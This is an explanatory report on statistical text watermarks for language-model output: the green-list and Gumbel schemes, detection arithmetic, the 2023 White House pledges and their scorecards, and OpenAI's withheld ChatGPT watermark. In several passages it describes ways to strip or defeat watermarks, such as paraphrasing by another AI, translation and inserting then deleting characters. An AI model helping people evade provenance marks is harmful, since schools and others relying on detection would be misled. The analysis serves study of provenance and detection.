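# Text watermarks at AI companies: why they came late, and what outsiders can verify

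## How a text watermark works and what a company claims when it says it uses one

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording of text generated by a language model. Readers cannot see the pattern, but a program that has the right secret key can detect it. The watermark is meant to show that a text came from a particular company's model.

The modern idea goes back to 2022, when Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was spending a year at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. His main project was a watermark for the company's models. He wanted one because most of the misuses he could think of, from cheating on essays to mass propaganda, depended on hiding the model's part in the writing, as he explained that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Google later built a watermark into its Gemini models. Anthropic, which makes Claude,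 announced one in August 2026, the month European law began requiring AI companies to mark generated content. OpenAI followed in October with textGrain, starting with users in the European Union, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three quarters of an English word. A model's vocabulary typically contains 50,000 or more tokens. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Ordinary software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

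Tim Bray, a software developer, gives this example. After the words "my favorite tropical fruit is", a model might give mango a weight of 30, lychee 20 and papaya 10. The program then draws a number from 1 to 60. Numbers up to 30 yield mango, 31 to 50 lychee and the rest papaya, so a draw of 33 gives lychee. Over many runs, mango comes up half the time, lychee a third and papaya a sixth.

The random number usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting value (the seed) into a long series of numbers that looks random. The same seed always produces the same series. The company derives the seed from its secret key and the last few tokens of the text, so anyone with the key can later recompute the numbers from the text alone and check whether the words follow them more closely than they would by chance.

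Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves can later work out where they came from.

A watermarking scheme consists of a procedure that marks the model's output and a detector that takes a key and a text and returns yes or no. Wang (2025) describes these two parts for students at the University of California, San Diego, in *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*. In the schemes below, the detector does not need the model or the prompt.

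### The green-list method

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published the scheme that is easiest to follow by hand. For every new token, the software does the following:

1. It feeds the previous token (or the previous few) and the key into a function that outputs a seed.
2. It uses the seed to split the whole vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, here of equal size.
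3. It adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

A word that is green in one place may be red in another, because the seed changes with the preceding text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a public mode without a secret key, in which anyone who knows the function can rebuild the lists.

With δ at 2, a value the paper often uses, each green token's odds against any red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If a green token and a red token were equally likely before, the green one is now chosen 88% of the time. If the red token had a probability of 99% and the green one 1%, the red one is still chosen 93% of the time. The watermark therefore has a strong effect where several tokens are about equally likely and a weak effect where one is clearly right. A cruder version bans red tokens outright, and could forbid "Obama"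 right after "Barack".

To detect the mark, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts green tokens. Take a passage of 200 tokens, about 150 words. A writer who knows nothing of the lists lands on green half the time, as with a coin toss, so the detector expects 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = 7.07. Suppose it finds 130. The excess is 30, and dividing it by the standard deviation gives the z-score:

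z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.24

About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high. The general formula is z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)), where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green tokens found, and γ is the green share expected in unmarked text.

The 1 in 90,000 is the chance that an unmarked passage would score this high, not the chance that a human wrote the passage. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how many unmarked texts people check. A service that ran nine million of them through a detector with a threshold of 4.24 should expect around a hundred false alarms.

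Someone has to choose the detector's threshold, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly used z = 4. In a 200-token passage, that requires at least 129 green tokens and in theory wrongly flags 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. Allowing false alarms in 1% of unmarked texts would lower the minimum to 117 green tokens. A lower threshold catches more marked texts but also flags more unmarked ones, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. In their tests on 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the detector caught 98.4% of marked texts at z = 4 with δ at 2. With δ at 1, it caught 76.7% at z = 4 and 50.4% at z = 5.

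The coin-toss arithmetic also assumes that the tosses are independent, which isn't true when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name forty times will have forty green tokens from a single toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address this by counting each repeated sequence only once.

### The Gumbel method

Aaronson's scheme from 2022 keeps the model's probabilities unchanged. For each candidate token, the software uses the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate to compute a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look uniformly random to anyone without the key. The software then computes r^(1/p) for each candidate, where p is the probability the model gives it, and picks the candidate with the largest result.

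For Bray's fruit, p is 1/2 for mango, 1/3 for lychee and 1/6 for papaya. If the key yields r-values of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80, mango scores 0.70² = 0.49, lychee 0.90³ = 0.73 and papaya 0.80⁶ = 0.26, so the model writes "lychee". Papaya would need an r above roughly 0.95 to be chosen, because the rule lowers the scores of improbable words more.

Choosing the token with the largest r^(1/p) selects each token with exactly probability p. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is also the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. When r is uniformly random, −ln(r)/p has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. Among several such events, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the token probabilities, which sum to one, so that chance is p. The method is named after the Gumbel distribution because an equivalent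 procedure adds random noise from that distribution to the logarithm of each probability and chooses the token with the largest result.

The detector recomputes r for every token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). This doesn't require p, which the detector lacks because it has no access to the prompt. Winning tokens tend to have high r, so they tend to add more to the score; the lychee above adds 2.30. In unmarked text the average contribution is 1, so 200 tokens should score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14.1. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives the exact distribution of the score for unmarked text. The detector's operator can therefore choose a false positive rate first and calculate the threshold from it, with the same proviso about repeated phrases.

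Researchers call the Gumbel method unbiased because, averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps the probability that the model gave it. The green-list method is biased, since it makes green words more likely than the model would. But a company runs its service on one key or a small set of them, and under a fixed key the same run of preceding words always favors the same continuation. Sander and colleagues point out that if a short phrase recurs within an answer, the plain Gumbel method picks the same next word each time, which can lock the model into a loop. The usual fix is to switch the watermark off when a context repeats. The plain method also always gives the same reply to the same prompt, which is awkward for a commercial chatbot. TextSeal restores variety by alternating at random between two keys, and SynthID-Text, Google's method, does so by running a tournament among candidate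 words. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text.

### Why short, factual and edited texts carry less signal

Both methods depend on the next token being uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty, which is zero when the model can pick only one token and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson gave two cases in which a model has almost no choice of words. Asked for the first 200 prime numbers, it can only list them. After "The ball rolls down the", it gives "hill" a probability of more than 99%. Anthropic's examples are "2 + 2 =" and the word after "Principia" in a sentence about Isaac Newton's best-known book. Code usually carries less of the watermark than prose because it has to be exact, though comments in the code leave some room.

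Sander and colleagues state that watermarking raises the expected total Gumbel score by at least 0.645 times the entropy of the text, in natural units. The fruit choice has an entropy of about 1.01. If each of 200 tokens had that much entropy, the text would score at least 330 on average, more than nine standard deviations above the 200 of unmarked text. If every step were instead like "hill", with 99% on one word and 1% on another, the guaranteed gain would be only about 7 points, or half a standard deviation, which no detector could distinguish from chance.

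A longer text can make up for some of this. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens a detector needs grows with 1/entropy², so halving the average entropy quadruples the text required. Cutting the chance of a wrong answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles it. Early tests of a prototype built by Aaronson's colleague Jan Hendrik Kirchner suggested that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal.

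Experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues support the theory. Their detector found the watermark in all 375 passages whose entropy lay above the bottom quarter, so all its misses came from the most predictable quarter. One was an ice hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format, which scored z = 2.40. Another was a sports story that the model had largely memorized from a human original, which scored −1.13. Google DeepMind (2024) likewise warned that its watermark works less well on factual prompts than on essays or scripts.

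Editing also weakens the signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a bad case for the detector, in which every token of a 1,000-token text is green and an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each change can turn two tokens red, the new one and its neighbor, which leaves 600 green and a z-score of 6.3, still far above the threshold. The same attack on a 200-token text, with 40 changes, leaves 120 green and a z-score of only 2.8. Aaronson said from the start that a user could defeat the scheme by asking a second AI to paraphrase the output, or by having the model write in French and running the result through a translation program.

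### Style detectors, logs and file metadata

Much public discussion confuses watermarks with other ways of spotting AI text. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero don't use a key. They look for habits of style, and according to Anthropic, Claude's include frequent use of the word "quietly". Anyone can run such a tool without the AI company's help, and it works on models whose output isn't watermarked, but it makes errors. Aaronson recalled people finding that early tools flagged the Declaration of Independence and parts of the Bible, and argued that the task gets harder as models get better at writing like people. Wang wrote in lecture slides that AI classifiers "do not quite work". A style detector's false positive rate also has to be measured by testing and may differ between groups of writers, whereas a watermark's follows from the key's randomness, whoever wrote the text.

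A company could also log everything its model writes and check suspect texts against the log. Aaronson considered this and saw a privacy problem, since answers about near-matches could reveal what other customers had been doing. A log also cannot distinguish text that only the model wrote from text that anybody would write, such as a list of primes.

File metadata is the third alternative. Content Credentials, an industry standard also known as C2PA, attach a signed note on origin to an image or document. As OpenAI acknowledges, such notes can disappear when someone uploads, converts or takes a screenshot of a file, and they stay behind when someone copies text out of a document. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a background paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, describes a C2PA scheme that does survive copying and pasting,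 because it writes the signed note into the plain text as a run of invisible characters. According to the Docs.rs manual for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this scheme, the C2PA specification reserves the scheme for cases where no other way of embedding is feasible, and the library can remove the characters as easily as insert them. A statistical watermark adds no characters. Anthropic says this of Claude's watermark, and a reader can check that claim without a key by listing the characters in a reply.

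### Six claims in one sentence

Little else about a company's watermark is as easy to check. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, imagined police bringing OpenAI a letter connected with a terrorist attack and asking whether its model wrote it. If OpenAI said no, he asked, how would the police know it had run the detector? Aaronson replied that one would want a scheme with two keys, a private one for inserting the watermark and a public one for checking it, but he did not know how to build one. Publishing the single key of an ordinary scheme would let everyone run the detector, but it would also let a cheat keep editing until the detector stopped flagging the text, and let a forger write something vile and add OpenAI's watermark to it.

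So most statements about a watermark reach the public as promises. A promise is a verifiable commitment if the company states it precisely enough, and leaves enough evidence, for a third party to establish whether it was kept. A third party here means anyone other than the company: a researcher, a journalist, an auditor or a regulator. "We watermark our text" fails on precision alone, because it bundles at least six claims:

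1. Application: the company really does put a mark in its model's output.
2. Coverage: the mark is present in these models, products, settings and regions.
3. Detection: the detector finds the mark in a stated share of marked texts.
4. False positives: the detector wrongly flags no more than a stated share of unmarked texts.
5. Quality: the mark does not make the text worse.
6. Anonymity: the mark does not identify the user.

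Application is the simplest of these claims to check with the key, because a tester can generate some text and run the detector. Without the key, an outsider has to infer the mark from the model's behavior. Desyatirikov (2026) tried this on Claude in *Watermark Claims Under Test* and had to rely on Anthropic's statements about which models were marked.

A watermark may cover less of a company's output than a headline suggests. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks as of early December 2026. For six older ones, it warns that the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Finding no watermark in text generated by one of those six at an unusual temperature would therefore not show that the company's claim was false.

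A single detection percentage is close to meaningless without the test conditions. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a false positive target of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words are changed. A company could truthfully advertise either figure for the same watermark. A checkable claim would include the length, language and type of text, the amount of editing and the false positive rate. OpenAI does not oversell the technique, which it calls an early technology "with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

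At a false positive rate of 1%, a school that checked a thousand honest essays would wrongly flag about ten. Much lower rates are possible in theory, but confirming them takes a lot of text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw at most one false alarm in any run of about 500 passages, which fits their theoretical rate of 3 in 100,000 but would fit a rate thirty times higher just as well. To test the lower figure, an outsider would need hundreds of thousands of unmarked texts and the company's permission to run them through its detector.

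The mathematics of unbiased schemes gives reassurance that the watermark does not reduce the quality of each single word. By itself, it does not cover whole answers, because of the repeated phrases described above, or mistakes in a company's implementation. Experiments can check for these problems. Sander and colleagues had people compare marked and unmarked answers 6,000 times in five languages and found no perceptible difference. But the comparison requires the same model with the watermark switched off, which, as Desyatirikov notes, an external auditor does not have.

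Users probably care most about the claim of anonymity, which the design of the schemes does not guarantee. Researchers have built multi-bit watermarks, which encode a short message in the text, such as an account number, whereas the methods above show only that the text is marked. A company could also identify customers with a plain watermark by giving each one a separate key and noting which key matched. Anthropic states that nothing in its watermark or key could reveal a user, an organization or a chat. A detector that returns only yes or no cannot confirm that, because its output would look the same whether the company used one key for everybody or a million keys. To verify the claim, a third party would have to see how the company assigns its keys.

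## The 2023 White House pledges and the outsiders who scored them

The big American AI companies made their first joint public promise about watermarks at the White House in July 2023, and it covered only sound and images. Seven companies signed that month: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives these dates and scores all 16 companies on their promises.

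### What the companies promised

The signers accepted eight voluntary commitments, ranging from security testing to research on bias. The fifth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), calls for "robust provenance, watermarking, or both, for AI-generated audio or visual content". Provenance means a record of where a file came from, such as C2PA metadata. The companies also agreed to build tools to determine whether their own system made a given piece of content, and to work with industry bodies on a shared technical framework. The mark should identify the service or model but "need not include any identifying user information".

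Some people thought the pledge also covered text. DW's *AI*, a news report by Germany's international broadcaster, listed text among the things the companies would watermark, although its own source, a White House official, said that the pledge "applies to audio and visual content". The administration's announcement made this mistake easy because it described mechanisms "to ensure that users know when content is AI generated" (quoted in Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*). That phrase on its own would cover a chatbot's essay, but the detailed clause would not.

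The clause sets no deadline, required detection rate or limit on false positives, and it names nobody to check the result. The Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement that some of the eight commitments call for outside oversight but don't specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies to account (carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023).

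### What could count as a breach

Wording this loose leaves few ways to break the promise. Consider what a signer could do without clearly violating it:

- Launch a chatbot with no text watermark. Text is outside the clause, so OpenAI broke nothing it had signed when it kept its own text watermark unreleased.
- Launch an unmarked image generator that is no better than those of mid-2023. The July version applies only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with DALL-E 2 as the example for images. In September the White House changed the yardstick to each company's own most advanced model.
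- Launch a powerful image generator before the watermark is ready. The duty to mark applies to systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and a company can always say that development continues.
- Rely on metadata that a screenshot removes. Critics could object that this is not "robust", but the drafters never defined the word.
- Build a detector and keep it in-house. The companies promised to develop such tools, not to let the public use them.

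To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show that a company had a finished watermark but released a new, sufficiently powerful image or audio model with neither a watermark nor provenance data. Even then, the company could argue that the output was exempt. The clause excludes content that people can easily tell from reality, and content designed to be recognizable as a company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice. The second exemption probably covers the spoken replies that Anthropic had added to Claude by August 2025.

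### Scoring the companies by their own documents

No criteria existed for measuring compliance, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original wording, and applied them to all 16 signers. They accepted as evidence only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

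The researchers first gathered each company's main documents. They then ran a standard query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, to find what they had missed. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than it sounds. About half of the final scores were positive, and two people who each guessed "positive" half the time would agree on about half the pairs by chance.

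The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The fifth of the eight commitments had by far the highest average score, at 92%.

That 92% is close to useless as a measure of watermarking. The four indicators behind it cover marks on audio, marks on images, detection tools and work on standards, but not text. Eight of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and the researchers gave them all four points by default. Anthropic therefore scored 100% although it had not announced a watermark of any kind. The other eight companies averaged about 84%. Six got all four points, Stability AI got three, and Apple got none because it had said it intended to label AI images but had published no evidence of doing so.

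The default points also raise the overall scores. Without the four marking indicators, Inflection's score would drop from 37% to 27%. Defaults also seem to explain why the paper gives the average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The gap matches the effect of the full marks that Palantir received in one table for not being a frontier developer.

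The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so it can overstate or understate what they do. The team gave a point when it found a suitable document. OpenAI earned its points for audio and images by stating that it had put tamper-resistant watermarks on such content, and the team did not test any files for the scoring. A zero means only that the team found no document good enough. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commitments do not require a company to publish anything, so a company could keep its word without saying so and score zero. They also point out that companies control their own scores by choosing what to disclose.

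Earlier checks were less systematic. On the pledges' first anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, her article found progress on watermarking and security testing but less on information sharing and public reporting. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published that month, called adherence "patchy".

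### Looking for text marks, and testing images

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked more directly which companies mark their output at all. It covered seven developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed the White House pledges, while xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had not. For text, the institute found a watermark in use only at Google. It listed OpenAI's text watermark as "research-only" and "not shipped", and entered "none found" for the other five.

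The institute again searched documents, but it also accepted journalism. Its OpenAI entry relies on a report in The Verge, which Wang and colleagues would have had to ignore. Several of the institute's links contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to the web addresses it supplies, so a chatbot probably did some of the searching. When such a search turns up nothing, "none found" is the accurate label, because the search can't rule out a watermark that a company never mentioned in public.

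Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), researchers at Maastricht University, examined the products themselves in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They picked 50 popular image generators and made at least two pictures with each. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the system refused, of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They read the documentation and any available code, and extracted the metadata from the files. They also ran Google's detector, the C2PA checker, and a decoder for an open-source watermark used with models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs.

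They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. Among companies that run their own image model in their own product, the share was 8 of 10. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark (Google's Gemini used both).

Only two of the eight providers with an invisible watermark, Google and Stability AI, had disclosed it. The researchers discovered the other six by running the open-source decoder. In five of those six cases, the watermark appeared in only some of the pictures. A survey of documents would have missed both the six watermarks and the gaps in coverage. Some of these providers may not have known about the watermark, since it comes with software that many of them had probably taken from others.

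Testing has limits too. Rijsbosch and colleagues could detect only watermarks that had a published detector, and they acknowledge that they may have missed undisclosed, non-standard ones. Some products had no download button, and saving the picture another way may have destroyed its metadata. The sample per system was also small. If a system marks half its pictures at random, two pictures will both be unmarked a quarter of the time. The 19 is not purely a count of detected marks, because a statement in a provider's documentation was enough to qualify.

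The three assessments overlap for a handful of companies:

| Company | Wang and colleagues: marking score, end of 2024 | Future of Life Institute: text, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute: images, July 2025 | Rijsbosch and colleagues: images, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100%, by default | None found | Makes no images | Not in sample |
| Google | 100% | Watermark | Watermark | Watermark and metadata |
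| Meta | 100% | None found | Watermark, restricted detector | Not in sample |
| OpenAI | 100% | Research only | C2PA metadata | C2PA |
| xAI | Did not sign | None found | None found | Metadata |

The xAI row shows why "none found" should be read with care. The institute found no marking of xAI's images, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found metadata in them identifying them as AI-generated. xAI may have changed its product between the two checks, or its public documents may not have mentioned a mark that was already there. A difference in definition can't explain the conflicting results, because the institute counted metadata as marking for OpenAI.

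Anthropic's perfect score is compatible with the "none found" for its text, because the score concerns a promise about sound and images. The company also described its own position at the time, which is better evidence than a search that found nothing.

Nobody could have repeated the Maastricht test on chatbots in 2025. Copied text normally has no metadata, and the only text watermark in use was Google's, with an online detector that only a limited group could use.

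### What the companies replied, and whether the pledges still hold

At least eight signers have published accounts of how they meet the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims. Meta, for instance, said it had met the commitment to share information with companies and governments by releasing material about its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers counted that as public reporting, which is a different commitment. They praised Anthropic for keeping a page that lists its promises next to the actions it has taken, but noted that the page doesn't show whether those actions were enough.

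Anthropic's position on watermarks changed across successive versions of that page. In November 2024, Anthropic (2024) included the White House pledges in a list of eight voluntary commitments. It wrote that watermarking was "most commonly applied to image outputs", that Claude produced only text, and that it was following developments. The August 2025 version, Anthropic (2025), kept the point about images and added that the company did not provide image outputs. By July 23, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had removed the remark about images and wrote that it was "preparing for compliance with applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines". It gave the law as its reason and did not mention the 2023 promise, which had never required a watermark on text.

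In early 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

Whether the pledges still apply in late 2026 depends on the original document, which says the companies intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The pledges did not end with the Biden administration. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the pledges were separate from that order, and Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had undone them.

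The drafters never specified whose regulations would replace the pledges, so a company could argue that the EU's marking rule, in force since August 2026, has replaced the fifth commitment. They more likely meant American rules, since the White House presented the pledges as a first step toward binding obligations and promised to seek legislation from Congress. On that reading, a company that signed is still committed to marking its images and audio for American users, although the document sets no penalty for stopping.

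## OpenAI's unreleased ChatGPT watermark, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI had a prototype text watermark in November 2022, the month it launched ChatGPT. It had not released the watermark by August 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that it had been ready for about a year. The White House pledge did not cover text, so the delay did not break it. The leak and OpenAI's reply show in unusual detail why a company might hold back a safety measure that works.

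### From prototype to leak

Scott Aaronson told students in Austin that November that he hoped OpenAI would add the watermark to future GPT models. One student asked him to delay it until May 2026, "just until after I graduate". OpenAI did not announce a watermark for its products until October 2026.

In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier, a tool that guesses from style whether an AI wrote a text. It surveyed the public and its own users about detection in April and withdrew the classifier in July. The watermark was ready by about August 2023, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one of them said, as quoted in *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

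OpenAI did not tell the public that it had made this much progress. In a March 2024 case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidelines on synthetic media, OpenAI (2024) wrote only that it had hired a researcher in 2022 to work on text watermarking.

Early that June, staff discussed the watermark again and decided to look at less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by the fall for influencing public opinion and legislation. Without one, OpenAI would risk its "credibility as responsible actors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024). The Journal published its story on August 4. OpenAI replied the same day by updating its May blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), to confirm that it had a text watermarking method and was still considering it.

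The survey results and a figure of "99.9%" effectiveness come from the leaked documents. The claim that the watermark was ready comes from both documents and unnamed staff, and the remark about the button comes from one unnamed person. OpenAI called the method "highly accurate" and listed drawbacks, but its update did not confirm the numbers or the date.

In August 2026, Aaronson wrote under his own name in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that OpenAI's leaders had decided against deploying the watermark, "worried mostly about risks to the product". The risk was that customers might dislike the idea and switch to a model without a watermark. Aaronson knew the project firsthand, but he was a visiting scientist rather than one of the leaders, and he had wanted them to release it.

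### Losing users to rivals

The leaked surveys support Aaronson's account. The passage of the Journal's story quoted by Willison (2024), in *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, gives three results, all from April 2023:

- People worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one.
- 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations.
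- Nearly 30% of them said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't.

That last question was about a case in which a rival offers unmarked text, so the answers don't show how many users would mind if every chatbot had a watermark. Some news reports left out this condition. The Decoder wrote that nearly a third of users would be put off by a text detector, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* reported that close to a third of the user base wouldn't like it.

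The four-to-one margin also leaves the level of support unclear. It could mean 80% in favor and 20% against, or 40% and 10% with half undecided. The survey may be the 2023 poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentioned in its case study, but OpenAI gave no results there and did not connect the two. The margin does not contradict the 30%, because the public was judging detection in general, and many people would like a way to spot other people's AI text, while the users were judging a change to a product they used themselves.

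Users' survey answers are weak evidence of what they will do. Switching to another chatbot takes more effort than saying "I'd use it less", and because the watermark is invisible, nothing in daily use would remind them of it. "Less" is also vague. If the 30% are average users and each cuts back by a tenth, total use falls by 3%. If each cuts back by half, it falls by 15%. The survey could also understate the loss, because people who use ChatGPT to cheat may not admit that a detector would drive them away. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that a sizable minority disliked the idea and that some would leave, but not how many.

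Willison, a software developer, thought the competition argument was decisive. With several good chatbots on the market, he wrote, a watermark is "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage", since a determined cheat can pick a chatbot without one. The best reply is that this is a coordination problem, which a shared standard or a law could solve. Aaronson had raised the idea of a standard in 2022, comparing it to robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask search engines not to index their pages. The big search engines follow it, and he thought watermarks could spread the same way once somebody showed that they were inexpensive and did not hurt the output.

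One Daily Nous reader expected Google and Anthropic to follow OpenAI in watermarking text to avoid looking irresponsible, while another expected them to profit by refusing. The survey supports the second view, at least in the short run. Aaronson had hoped that California would require watermarks from everybody, but the state exempted text.

In its public reply in August 2024, OpenAI said its teams had prioritized audio and visual content because it was widely considered riskier. It did not mention rivals. Those priorities would explain slow research, but they don't explain well why OpenAI kept a finished tool unreleased.

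### What "99.9% effective" could mean

According to the Journal, the documents rated the watermark "99.9% effective when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". This may be the detection rate, which is the share of marked texts that the detector flags, or the overall accuracy, which is the share of all texts, marked and unmarked, that it classifies correctly. Overall accuracy can be high even when the detector misses every marked text. If 100 of 10,000 essays are marked, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The wording fits a detection rate better because it refers to text that ChatGPT created, but in that case the false positive rate is missing.

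It is also unclear how much text is "enough." Justin Fisher, commenting on Daily Nous, objected that it might mean many books' worth, and that the figure doesn't show how well detection works on short essays that a student has lightly edited.

His point about editing holds, but his estimate of many books is probably far too pessimistic. OpenAI's later system allows a rough estimate. According to Rijo, it catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages at a false positive target of 1%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average marked passage scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the average unmarked one. Catching 99.9% of marked texts while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others would require a gap of about 6.2 standard deviations. The gap grows with the square root of the length, so the text must be (6.2 / 3.2)² ≈ 3.8 times as long. That is about 760 tokens, or some 570 words,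 which is shorter than many student essays.

The estimate assumes that the 2023 watermark was about as strong as the 2026 one and that every text carries the same signal per word. Factual or formulaic texts carry less signal and would need to be longer to be detected as reliably. Still, 99.9% is believable for an unedited, full-length essay.

### False accusations

OpenAI wrote in its August 2024 update that the watermark had a low false positive rate but would still produce many false positives in total if applied to large volumes of text. The 69% in the user survey shared this worry, although their answers reflect their expectations, not the detector's actual error rate.

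How much a flag is worth depends on how common marked text is. Suppose a group of schools checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 80% of the marked ones:

| Marked essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 9 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 80 | about 10 | 11% |

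With 1,000 marked essays, 90 of the 890 flags are wrong. With only 100 marked essays, the same detector produces 179 flags, of which 99 are wrong, so a teacher who treats a flag as proof will be wrong more often than right. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces the number of wrong flags by 90%. The table uses a detection rate of 80% throughout, but in practice a stricter threshold misses more marked essays unless the essays are longer.

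The schools would also need to know what the 1% applies to, because the detector the Journal described could score a whole document or a portion of it. If it checks a 1,200-token essay as six separate passages, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest student has about a 6% chance of at least one flag.

The operator chooses the detection threshold and can make it very strict for long texts, so none of this is a reason to abandon watermarks. Holding the watermark back still left students exposed to false accusations, because schools and employers were already using style detectors. Gizmodo had reported on writers who lost work after such tools wrongly flagged them. A student's risk of false accusation under the watermark should be compared with the risk under those tools.

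### The classifier OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had released one of those tools itself. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a set of difficult English examples and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 essays were written by AI, the classifier would flag 260 of them correctly and 810 human-written essays wrongly. OpenAI took the classifier offline on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy.

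The classifier's failure is weak evidence about watermarks, because the classifier had no hidden signal to look for. OpenAI had fine-tuned a language model to tell human and AI texts apart, using pairs of texts on the same topic. The AI texts came from many models, including some made by other organizations. The classifier therefore had to find differences in style that held across all those models and all human writers, and OpenAI warned that it could be extremely confident and wrong about texts unlike its training data. A watermark detector only has to find a pattern that the company put there. People at OpenAI knew this difference well, since the classifier announcement lists as authors both Aaronson and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who built the watermark prototype.

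According to its case study, OpenAI also withdrew the tool because it was concerned that people relied on it for consequential decisions despite its clearly stated limits. A more accurate detector does not solve that problem and might make it worse, because teachers have better reason to trust it.

### Rewriting and translation

Another reason OpenAI gave was that users could remove the watermark. OpenAI wrote that it was effective against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but weaker against translation and rewording by another AI model. A user could also ask ChatGPT to insert a special character between every two words and then delete those characters.

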